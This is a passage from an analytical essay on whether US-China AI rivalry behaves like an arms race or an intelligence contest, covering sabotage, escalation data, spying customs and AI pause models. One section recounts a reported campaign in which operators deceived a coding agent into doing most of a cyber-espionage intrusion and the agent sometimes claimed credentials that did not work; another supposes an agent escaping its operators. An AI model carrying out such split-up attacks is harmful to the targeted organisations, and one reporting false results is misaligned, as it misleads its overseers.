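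If cases of sabotage appeared, their timing and targets would help show their purpose. Under MAIM, a state should give some kind of warning, then attack the leading project as it nears fully automated research, and stop if the rival backs down. In an ordinary intelligence contest, saboteurs would give no warning and would harass any laboratory they could get into, including those well behind.

A government's inaction could also be evidence about MAIM. It would count heavily against the proposal if records later showed that Beijing knew an American laboratory had handed its research over to AI systems, believed this was dangerous and could have disrupted it, but chose not to. If the records instead showed that an American president had slowed a project after a private Chinese warning, though the public might have seen none of this, Hendrycks and his co-authors would have been right.

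## Which model better predicts escalation

A state considering sabotaging a rival's training run has to guess whether the victim would go to war over it. In the arms-race model, the answer depends on which side is pulling ahead, while the intelligence-contest model predicts that victims will tolerate most covert operations. Nobody has fought a war over frontier AI, so the evidence has to come from other rivalries. Political scientists have counted for decades how often arms races end in war, and more recently they have studied what follows covert and cyber operations.

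### Arms races and war

The statistical debate began in earnest with Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). Wallace checked which of 99 serious disputes between major powers had turned into war. He fitted a curve to each power's military spending to find how fast it was growing, then multiplied the two rates and treated a high product as an arms race. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race and only three of the 71 without one.

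Critics soon pointed out that multiplying the two rates can make a build-up by one side look like a race. Growth of 30 percent on one side and 4 percent on the other gives a product of 120, while two rivals each growing at 10 percent score only 100. Miller (2025), a political scientist, adds that Wallace never made the measure public, so nobody could repeat the analysis. Critics also objected that much of the support for Wallace's finding came from the two world wars, which he had split into separate pairs of enemies, so that a war between two groups of three powers would count as nine wars.

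Diehl (1983), in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result with a different measure and found only a small difference, which could easily have been due to chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. War was more common after arms races in every test, and leaving out the most contested cases from the world wars changed little. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years. Miller's own analysis, which uses newer data and counts only wars with at least 1,000 deaths, gives figures similar to Sample's.

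| Study | Disputes with an arms race that led to war | Disputes without one that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, in one of her tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Sample's and Miller's figures suggest that war is about three times as likely after an arms race, but that roughly three-quarters of disputes with an arms race still end without war.

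Studies that start from disputes also leave out any arms race that prevented a dispute. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals are in arms races, and fear keeps 80 of them from having a dispute. If five of the other 20 pairs go to war, a study of disputes would find that 25 percent of races led to war, when the true figure is 5 percent. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, and they found no sign of deterrence.

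Arming may be a symptom of hostility rather than a cause of war, since countries that hate each other tend both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to control for existing hostility and still found a link, but no statistical method can fully separate an arms race from the quarrel behind it.

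*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) gives more hopeful evidence on military build-ups. Across 161 countries over 75 years, those that raised military spending were no more likely to be in a conflict over the next two or three years, and slightly less likely after ten. A 12 percent increase went with a 2 percent fall in the chance of conflict, which would take the average country from 26 percent to about 25.5. The fall came mainly from civil wars. For pairs of countries, Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect on direct fighting, although conflict fell when they also counted support for each other's enemies. These results do not contradict Sample's, because one country can raise its spending without any rival doing the same, but they suggest that a build-up by itself is not especially dangerous.

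None of this transfers well to the United States and China. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) found that the pattern of escalation among major states disappeared after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are one possible reason, but major states have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that the data can hardly show whether arms races between them are still dangerous. The studies also measure military budgets, which would not include a data centre that an American company built for its customers.

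Sample also found that disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than other disputes under almost all circumstances. This finding may matter more for AI because China claims Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A dispute over Taiwan therefore seems more likely to cause a war than a training run does.

### What follows a cyber operation

Research on cyber conflict began with many alarming predictions and little data. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) object to sweeping claims based on a few observations. In an earlier study covering 2001 to 2011, they found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict, and that most of that conflict was minor. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the dataset, which records the target,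 method, severity and aim of 433 incidents.

No cyber operation is known to have started a conventional war. Victims that retaliate often do so with cyber operations of their own. In 2012, after Stuxnet, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran flooded American banks' websites with traffic and wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

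This record supports the intelligence-contest model, but attackers choose their operations partly by guessing what the victim will tolerate, so the data mostly show how victims respond to operations the attacker thought were safe. They can't show what would happen after an attack that ruined a billion-dollar training run, because no rival is known to have tried one. The dataset also relies on public attribution, which leaves out operations both sides kept quiet.

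Experiments can test responses to attacks that nobody has carried out. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had Americans read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on their country. People were much more reluctant to escalate after a cyber attack than after the others, even when the damage was the same. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) describe this as a debate between effects-based and means-based views of escalation, and the experiments support the means-based view. Schneider similarly found that players rarely answered cyber attacks with force in war games that American officials played from 2011 to 2016.

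If people judge AI sabotage the same way, corrupting a training run would be much safer than bombing the data centre, even if both caused the same delay. But survey respondents are not responsible for the outcome, and the public might be less forgiving if a president had told them that the country's future depended on AI.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a war game with 580 players. Some teams had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their secret access too much and so attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. A government might make a similar mistake with AI if it were sure it could switch off a rival's systems at the start of a war.

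An author interviewed in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) defends using the record of ordinary cyber operations to think about nuclear risk, on which there is very little data, and criticizes analogies such as Pearl Harbor for drawing attention to unlikely scenarios. The same approach is reasonable for AI, within limits. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* notes that two nuclear-armed peers have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. States that respond calmly in ordinary times may not do so when both sides have put their forces on alert.

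### Secrets that both sides keep

Victims of a secret attack sometimes help the attacker hide it. Austin Carson, a political scientist, explains why in *Secret Wars* (2018). From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence found out, partly by hearing pilots speak Russian on the radio, but Washington did not tell the public. Both governments wanted to keep the war inside Korea.

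Carson thinks the silence helped in two ways. It kept the American public from demanding retaliation, which leaders might have found hard to refuse. It also gave each government evidence that the other wanted to limit the war, since the Soviets were taking the trouble to disguise their pilots and Washington was passing up an easy chance to embarrass Moscow.

In 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor in Syria. This raid is closer to an attack on an AI project, because the reactor could have changed the balance of power. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor. The silence made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate, though Syria was much weaker than Israel and might have held back anyway.

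In both cases the victim's government controlled the evidence. In the United States, a private company would probably be the first to discover that a training run had been sabotaged. It would have investors to inform, employees who might talk to journalists, and perhaps a commercial reason to explain why its new model was late. The Chinese government could more easily keep a Chinese company quiet. If Carson is right about the importance of public pressure, the same act of sabotage would be more likely to cause a crisis if the victim were American.

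### A promise that the rising state cannot make

The hardest case for the intelligence-contest model is a state that fears its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. The statistics on arms races don't help much here, because they mostly concern rivals that build up together, while the danger in this case comes from one side getting far ahead.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave the standard explanation of why shifts in power can lead to war. War is destructive, so two states should usually both prefer a deal that reflects who would probably win. When power is shifting, however, the rising state will be able to demand a better deal later, and it can't credibly promise not to, which is called a commitment problem. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

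Take two states that have something worth 1 to divide in each of two periods. If they fight in the first, the winner takes everything in both. The declining state would win with probability p1, so war is worth 2p1 to it. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it everything now, which is worth 1. In the second period the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to p2, so the rising state has no reason to give it more than p2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p2, and war pays if:

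2p1 − p2 > 1

If p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.1, the left side is 1.3. War is worth 1.4 and peace only 1.1, so the declining state attacks even though its rival has offered it everything available today. If sabotage slows the shift so that p2 = 0.5, the left side is 0.9 and the declining state does better by staying at peace. Theft could have the same effect, because a state that can copy its rival's models declines more slowly. In this example, anything that keeps p2 at 0.4 or above removes the motive for war. An active intelligence contest could therefore prevent a war that the arms-race model would predict.

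The example assumes that both states know the odds and care equally about the two periods, that the rising state cannot limit its own future strength, and that war causes no losses. In the version with p2 = 0.1, a loss from war of more than 0.3 would be enough to prevent it. Between nuclear powers, even a small risk of nuclear war can amount to that much. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 20 for the declining state, or ten times everything at stake, a 2 percent chance of one is equivalent to a loss of 0.4.

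High costs of war also change the case for sabotage. If war would cost the declining state 2, fighting is worth 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 to it, less than the 1.1 it gets by accepting its decline, so nobody starts a war. But successful sabotage that raises p2 to 0.5 is worth 1.5. Even with a one in ten chance that the victim finds out and goes to war, attempting sabotage is worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.29. This is more than 1.1, so the declining state will try it, as it will whenever the chance of war is below about 19 percent.

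Sabotage can replace a war when states would lose little by fighting, but it can create a risk of war when they would lose so much that none would otherwise have chosen to fight. The United States and China are almost certainly in the second position, so sabotage seems less likely to prevent a war between them than the simpler example suggests.

A sabotaged state that expects to be much stronger next year would usually do better to repair the damage and wait than to escalate, unless it thinks the sabotage will continue until its lead is gone.

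States have mostly launched preventive attacks on countries that could not hit back very hard. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s. American officials considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964, but no attack came, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A rival's decisive lead in AI might frighten leaders more than a rival's first bomb did, but China and the United States can now do each other far more damage than China could do in 1964.

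### The Manhattan Trap and its critics

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence also imply that racing could provoke an attack. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If these assumptions are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could leave them without a nuclear deterrent. They might then attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was complete.

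Such an attack could be a cyber operation, a conventional strike, or even a tactical nuclear strike. The attacker would be betting that Washington would limit its response to avoid a full nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might prefer that gamble to the permanent loss of its security.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that needs so much power, hardware and staff is hard to hide. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thought it had a good chance of winning the race, but the race would then have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

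Espionage creates a related dilemma. If spies can steal the project's results, the United States gains little by racing, and if they can't, its rivals have more reason to attack. Keeping spies out might also require concentrating the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman also cite the role-playing exercises reported in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. As with the thefts in those games, though, the players had nothing real to lose.

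The argument is a good answer to anyone who already accepts its premises, but it does not show that a race would probably lead to war, because it depends on superintelligence being able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

Fearon disputes that premise in the collection on artificial general intelligence from Perry World House and RAND. A successful first strike would require thousands of steps to go right at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If AI made submarines easier to find, a threatened country could use more decoys, move submarines to large lakes or hide bombs on enemy territory. Fearon acknowledges that some of these countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. But a country that can preserve its deterrent has much less reason to risk attacking first. In the example, p2 would never fall to 0.1 on anything essential to the country's survival.

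In a formal model of arming, also by Fearon, war is more of a possibility. Two similar states either build up arms until neither could gain enough from a sudden further build-up to justify attacking, or fight at the start because reaching that level would cost too much. War is more likely when military technology favours attack and when the states value conquest more. The model suggests that rivalry over AI would be most dangerous if no amount of preparation could protect a country from a rival's sudden breakthrough.

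Even if Fearon is right, leaders who believe they are about to lose everything may still fight. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, gives the example of Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of desperation. Mueller adds that a motive is not enough for war, because leaders must also decide that an attack would serve their aims. China might prefer to let the Americans develop AI first, steal the results and put them to better use, in which case the option of espionage would give it a reason not to attack.

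Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, disagree in the same collection about whether speed is dangerous. Kreps, who assumes full artificial general intelligence is 15 to 30 years away, worries most about a long period in which governments can't tell what their rivals have. She would prefer faster progress if governments could observe it. Brundage expects computers to do almost all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The Cold War powers had years to work out what would deter each other, but he fears AI could change the strategic situation within weeks.

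Brundage's concern seems more pressing in late 2026. AI has progressed much faster than Kreps assumed, and without the openness her proposal requires. More openness would also have a drawback if Armstrong and colleagues are right that developers take less care when they know exactly how close their rivals are.

### Attacks run by AI agents

AI can also change how states carry out the secret operations that rivals have so far tolerated. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected in September. Anthropic judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

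The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. At its busiest, Claude often made several requests a second. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not released enough technical detail to check its account.

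The US government is not publicly known to have threatened force in response, which fits the intelligence-contest model. Espionage at machine speed need not escalate faster than ordinary espionage, because the victim still has time to think. Anthropic, for example, spent about ten days investigating. The risk of escalation is greater if defenders also let AI systems retaliate without human approval. Brundage calls the extreme version a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other before people understand what is happening.

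The number of attacks may matter more than their speed. If each intrusion has a one in 1,000 chance of accidentally shutting down something vital, such as a hospital network, the chance of at least one such accident is about 3 percent with 30 intrusions and about 95 percent with 3,000. A state that uses agents to attack far more targets could therefore cross a limit it meant to respect. War on the Rocks attributes the lack of escalation so far partly to features of cyber weapons that limit their impact, and AI agents could remove some of those limits.

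Agents could make attribution easier or harder. Anthropic could identify the group partly because the attack ran through its service, where it could examine the accounts and instructions. A spy service that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such record. Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits and tools, but many groups using the same model may look alike. An agent could also exceed its instructions, and the victim would then have to decide whether to believe a government that called the damage an accident.

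Doubt about who carried out an act of sabotage can both lower and raise the risk of war. A victim that doesn't know whom to blame may do nothing, and one that wants to avoid a fight can use the doubt as an excuse not to retaliate, much as Carson would expect. But a saboteur who expects to escape blame will take more risks, and a third country or a criminal group could provoke a crisis between two rivals by imitating one of them. Doubt probably helps to keep the peace in ordinary times, but in a crisis over a sudden lead, a government may assume that the rival it already fears is responsible.

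### What would settle the question

On present evidence, the intelligence-contest model better predicts how states respond to ordinary theft and minor sabotage, because they have tolerated hundreds of such operations without going to war. The arms-race model is more useful as a warning about the danger of a sudden lead, but the evidence for that danger is mostly theoretical, and nuclear weapons may deter even a frightened government from attacking.

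To compare the two models better, researchers need to start keeping a record before the next crisis. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) finds that researchers rarely measure escalation with clear, repeatable rules. They often count incidents or rate their severity instead, but neither method shows whether one act led to a more serious one. The article proposes deciding whether a case qualifies as conflict before deciding whether it escalated.

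Every three months, researchers could record the gap between the leading American and Chinese AI models, any newly exposed theft or sabotage, and each government's hostile acts, from expulsions and sanctions to military alerts. The most useful periods would have either a jump in the gap or an exposed operation, but not both, because crises result from changes in the gap under the arms race model and from exposed operations under the intelligence contest model. Major crises would be too rare for statistical analysis, so most of the evidence would have to come from smaller hostile acts.

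Researchers could cover the rest with war games in which some teams of current or former officials face a rival about to take a decisive lead, some discover an act of sabotage, some face both and some face neither. With 580 players in teams of five, each of the four versions would have 29 teams. The results would favour the arms-race model if teams threatened force mainly when they faced a decisive lead, whether or not they had discovered sabotage. Running the games in both countries would also show whether Chinese officials fear an American lead as much as Katzke and Futerman assume.

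## Which model better predicts restraint

Rivals that avoid war can still hurt each other in many smaller ways, and they often choose not to. Under the arms-race model, this restraint would take the form of treaties that limit what each side may build and let each check that the other complies. Under the intelligence-contest model, it would take the form of unwritten rules that forbid a few actions but leave both sides free to build and spy.

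### Bargaining without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how rivals can agree on a limit they have never discussed. He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than eleven o'clock for meeting someone, but people chose it because they expected the other person to expect it.

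Enemies can settle on a limit without discussing it, even if each would have preferred a different one. Schelling called this tacit bargaining. He thought it favoured limits that stand out, such as a river, a border, or the difference between using a weapon and not using it. Germany and the Western Allies both had poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefield. A limit of no gas is easier to understand than one that allows some, which would have to specify how much, where and against whom. A state that breaks a clear limit may also find no obvious place to stop.

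A rule against killing researchers is also all-or-nothing, but under a rule that allowed only a little theft, the thief and the victim would disagree about how much is a little.

States can tacitly limit weapons as well as conduct. In April 1964 President Johnson and Nikita Khrushchev announced cuts in their production of nuclear material for bombs without signing an agreement. An unwritten limit on building AI would therefore be possible too, though people who think rivals never hold back without verification would not expect one.

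### The treaties of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on nuclear weapons in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Both agreements barred each country from interfering with the other's "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites, or deliberately hiding things from them. They therefore protected a kind of spying, photographing other countries from space, that Washington did not publicly admit to until 1978.

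The arms-race model predicts this restraint, which was roughly limited to what satellites could verify. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. During the 1970s both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. Satellite images also revealed a serious breach of the missile defence treaty. In 1983 American analysts spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

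The intelligence-contest model explains some of the restraint, because the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated each other's spy satellites before they signed the treaties. In the early 1960s Soviet diplomats demanded a ban on spying from space, but they dropped the demand in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had spy satellites too. In 1972 the negotiators wrote down a limit that both countries had already observed for years.

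The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in April 1972, had no inspection system. A laboratory that makes germ weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, so satellites were little help. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its scale mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989.

Frontier AI partly resembles both cases. A satellite can find a large data centre as easily as a missile field, but it cannot show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. A cap on the size of data centres would therefore resemble the launcher limits, and developers would probably respond by getting more out of each chip, as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. A ban on a particular training method would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention.

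### Customs between spies

Cold War intelligence officers followed rules that were not in any treaty. The CIA and the KGB, the main Soviet spy service, generally did not kill each other's officers, even in cities where they knew who those officers were. A spy working under diplomatic cover could expect expulsion rather than prison. Governments traded some of the spies who lacked that cover. In February 1962, for example, the United States exchanged the Soviet spy Rudolf Abel for Francis Gary Powers, a pilot shot down over the Soviet Union. From 1983 the two services also had a private channel for sensitive matters. These rules did not protect the people they recruited. The Soviet Union executed about ten of the agents whom the CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed.

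Retaliation in kind helped enforce the rules. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations who had no diplomatic immunity. A week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow. Both men were free within six weeks.

Much of the evidence for these customs comes from the memoirs of retired officers, who have reason to make their profession sound honourable. Each service also had selfish reasons to behave this way, so some of what looks like a bargain may have been convenience. A service that watches an enemy officer may find the officer's agents, but if it kills the officer, it loses that chance and a replacement will soon arrive.

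### The 2015 accord on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, President Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The accord did not forbid spying for national security, and it did not provide for inspections. American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014, and the US government was preparing sanctions when the accord was reached.

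In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it believed were based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye thought that Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure had all contributed. Other analysts suspected that the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch.

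Better hiding could explain only part of such a large fall. If investigators had been finding 60 of every 100 break-ins, a 90 percent fall would leave them finding six. If the chance of detecting each break-in had meanwhile halved, those six would represent 20 real break-ins, still 80 percent fewer than before.

Specialists also disagree about how long the accord lasted, or whether it ever took full effect. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempted intrusions at American firms within weeks of the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less goodwill to lose by cheating.

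The episode partly supports the intelligence-contest model. Two rivals limited one kind of spying while continuing the rest, and the limit seems to have had some effect for a year or two. But they negotiated the limit in public, and China probably agreed partly to avoid sanctions, whereas Rovner considers deterrence mostly irrelevant in an intelligence contest.

### Why hidden breaches are so damaging

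A simple repeated game shows how much restraint depends on being able to detect a breach. In each round, two states either keep a limit or cheat. If both keep it, each gets R. A state that cheats while its rival keeps the limit gets T, which is larger than R. If the rival detects the breach, which happens with probability q, the limit ends permanently and each state gets only P in every later round. Each state values the next round at d times the present one, where d is between 0 and 1.

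By cheating once, a state gains T − R now. If its rival notices, it loses R − P in every round after that. All those later rounds together are worth d/(1 − d) times as much as one round today, so the expected loss is q(R − P)d/(1 − d). The limit holds if this loss is at least as large as the gain:

dq(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)

With R = 3 and P = 1, the chance of seeing a breach must be at least:

| Weight on the future (d) | If cheating is worth 5 (T = 5) | If cheating is worth 10 (T = 10) |
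|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.5 | 1 | No chance is high enough |

States that care a lot about the future can keep a limit even if they would miss most breaches. But states with d = 0.5 would have to catch every breach when T = 5.

Believing that the finish line is near, even mistakenly, undermines a limit in two ways. It raises T, because cheating might win the whole contest, and it lowers d, because the future relationship may not matter much longer. Suppose officials think each round has a 30 percent chance of ending the contest and making the limit irrelevant. A d of 0.9 then becomes 0.63, and with T = 5 the required chance of detection rises from 0.11 to 0.59. If they put the chance of the contest ending at 45 percent, even certain detection is not enough.

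The game leaves out false alarms, which are a serious problem for AI because training runs often fail by themselves. If, in 5 percent of rounds, one state wrongly believes that its rival has cheated, a limit that both are keeping has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. A milder punishment, such as a few rounds of retaliation, would make mistakes less harmful but also make cheating more attractive.

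### How spying can support restraint

Spying makes breaches of a limit more likely to be detected, so a government that wants the limit to last has reason to tolerate some spying on itself. Rovner (2021), in *Why Restraint in the Real World Encourages Digital Espionage*, makes a related argument about military restraint. A country that keeps fewer forces abroad needs intelligence to warn it of threats earlier, so that it has time to prepare. Digital espionage suits such a country because it puts few people at risk and provokes less anger than recruiting agents or sending troops. Rovner concludes that people who want a less military foreign policy should accept more of it.

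Some supporters of military restraint disagree. Rovner cites the political scientist Barry Posen, who warned that a fascination with secrets leads analysts to exaggerate dangers. Rovner answers that secret intelligence adds little when one country is obviously far stronger, but becomes more valuable as the gap shrinks and small differences start to matter. By that reasoning, the closer Chinese and American models get in capability, the more each government will want to spy on the other's laboratories, whether or not either wants a limit.

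His exceptions are important for AI. In a deep crisis, a country that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may be unable to tell whether the intruder means to watch or to disable its weapons. A laboratory that finds an intruder in its training software has the same problem, since a spy with that much access could also corrupt the training run. Spying from outside, by watching construction, power use and chip purchases, is much less alarming. It would help verify a limit on the size of data centres, but not a limit on how developers use them.

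### Limits that rivals might keep over AI

If Schelling and the repeated-game model are right, limits are most likely to last when they are clear and the victim would notice a breach. The table compares some candidate limits.

| Possible limit | Would the victim notice a breach? | Public record between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| No killing or kidnapping of AI researchers | Usually | No known case |
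| No bombing of data centres in peacetime | Always | No known case |
| No malware that spreads beyond its target | Usually, but perhaps not who sent it | No known case aimed at an AI laboratory |
| No corrupting of training runs | Often not | No known case, but victims might not know |
| No theft of model weights | Often not | No confirmed theft by a state |
| No distillation of a rival's models | Often, from account records | Chinese companies do it on a large scale |

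Distillation is the clearest case of a limit that nobody observes. The lack of recorded violations of the other limits does not prove restraint, because a state may lack the means or the motive to break them. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. The agencies thought the group was saving its access for a future conflict, so the absence of known damage was not necessarily a sign of restraint.

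Other states have killed scientists. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. China and the United States may have a tacit rule against killing each other's AI researchers, but they may also see little point in killing them. A laboratory with thousands of employees would barely slow down after losing one, and either country could retaliate in ways that Iran could not.

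The evidence that the two governments tolerate ordinary spying is slightly better. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, spying allegations connected with Nvidia did not come up when Trump met Xi in November. The allegations were already public, so this silence was not the shared secrecy that Carson describes. Washington also did not tolerate everything. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those it rents in other countries' data centres.

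### When a state would choose to pause

States can limit capability without trusting each other if each would rather stop than race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when that would be true of two self-interested states. Each state either races to superintelligence or pauses. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that nobody can control what it has built. A pausing state takes every precaution. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A loss of control harms each state by C, which can be greater than 1.

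When the states are equally capable, a state whose rival is pausing does better to pause as well if:

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

If the rival is racing, it does better to pause if:

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner's system is safe, or 0.85, and B is (1 − s)/σ. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins. When it is larger, luck matters more. The formulas give these thresholds:

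| Winner's advantage (W) | σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, the states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this range "Trust". A state in this range does not want to cheat on a rival that has paused, so it needs reassurance more than a threat of punishment. Good intelligence could provide that reassurance.

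A lead can prevent mutual restraint. If C is 3 and one state is ahead by 0.2 on the model's capability scale, with the other values as in the top row, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The follower then races, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. With the same C and no lead, both states would be willing to pause.

These results support a ban less than they appear to. In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, only more slowly and with no risk. A true moratorium would give neither state the prize, at least while it lasted, so states would probably have to fear losing control more to accept one. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. The game also has only one round and leaves out verification, which they acknowledge could make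 a moratorium impractical.

They argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and a series of international summits. They concede that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's order. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition.

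The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 shows why verification matters even when both sides want to stop. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. Other countries could detect large tests in the atmosphere, but not the preparations for them. A laboratory that had paused its training runs could likewise prepare to restart them by stockpiling chips and refining its methods.

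### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have talked about AI several times in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May and, as CNAS notes, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Statements from both governments, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe it in nearly the same words, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

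Trump's enthusiasm has varied. At the September meeting, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Within days he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fuller programme that would include sharing methods for testing models, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent's hope that the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". An alert channel could do that by reducing false alarms. If a Chinese AI agent escaped its operators and damaged an American network, a prompt warning might persuade Washington that it was an accident. But a government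 can lie about an accident, and an honest warning may reveal something about a secret model. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

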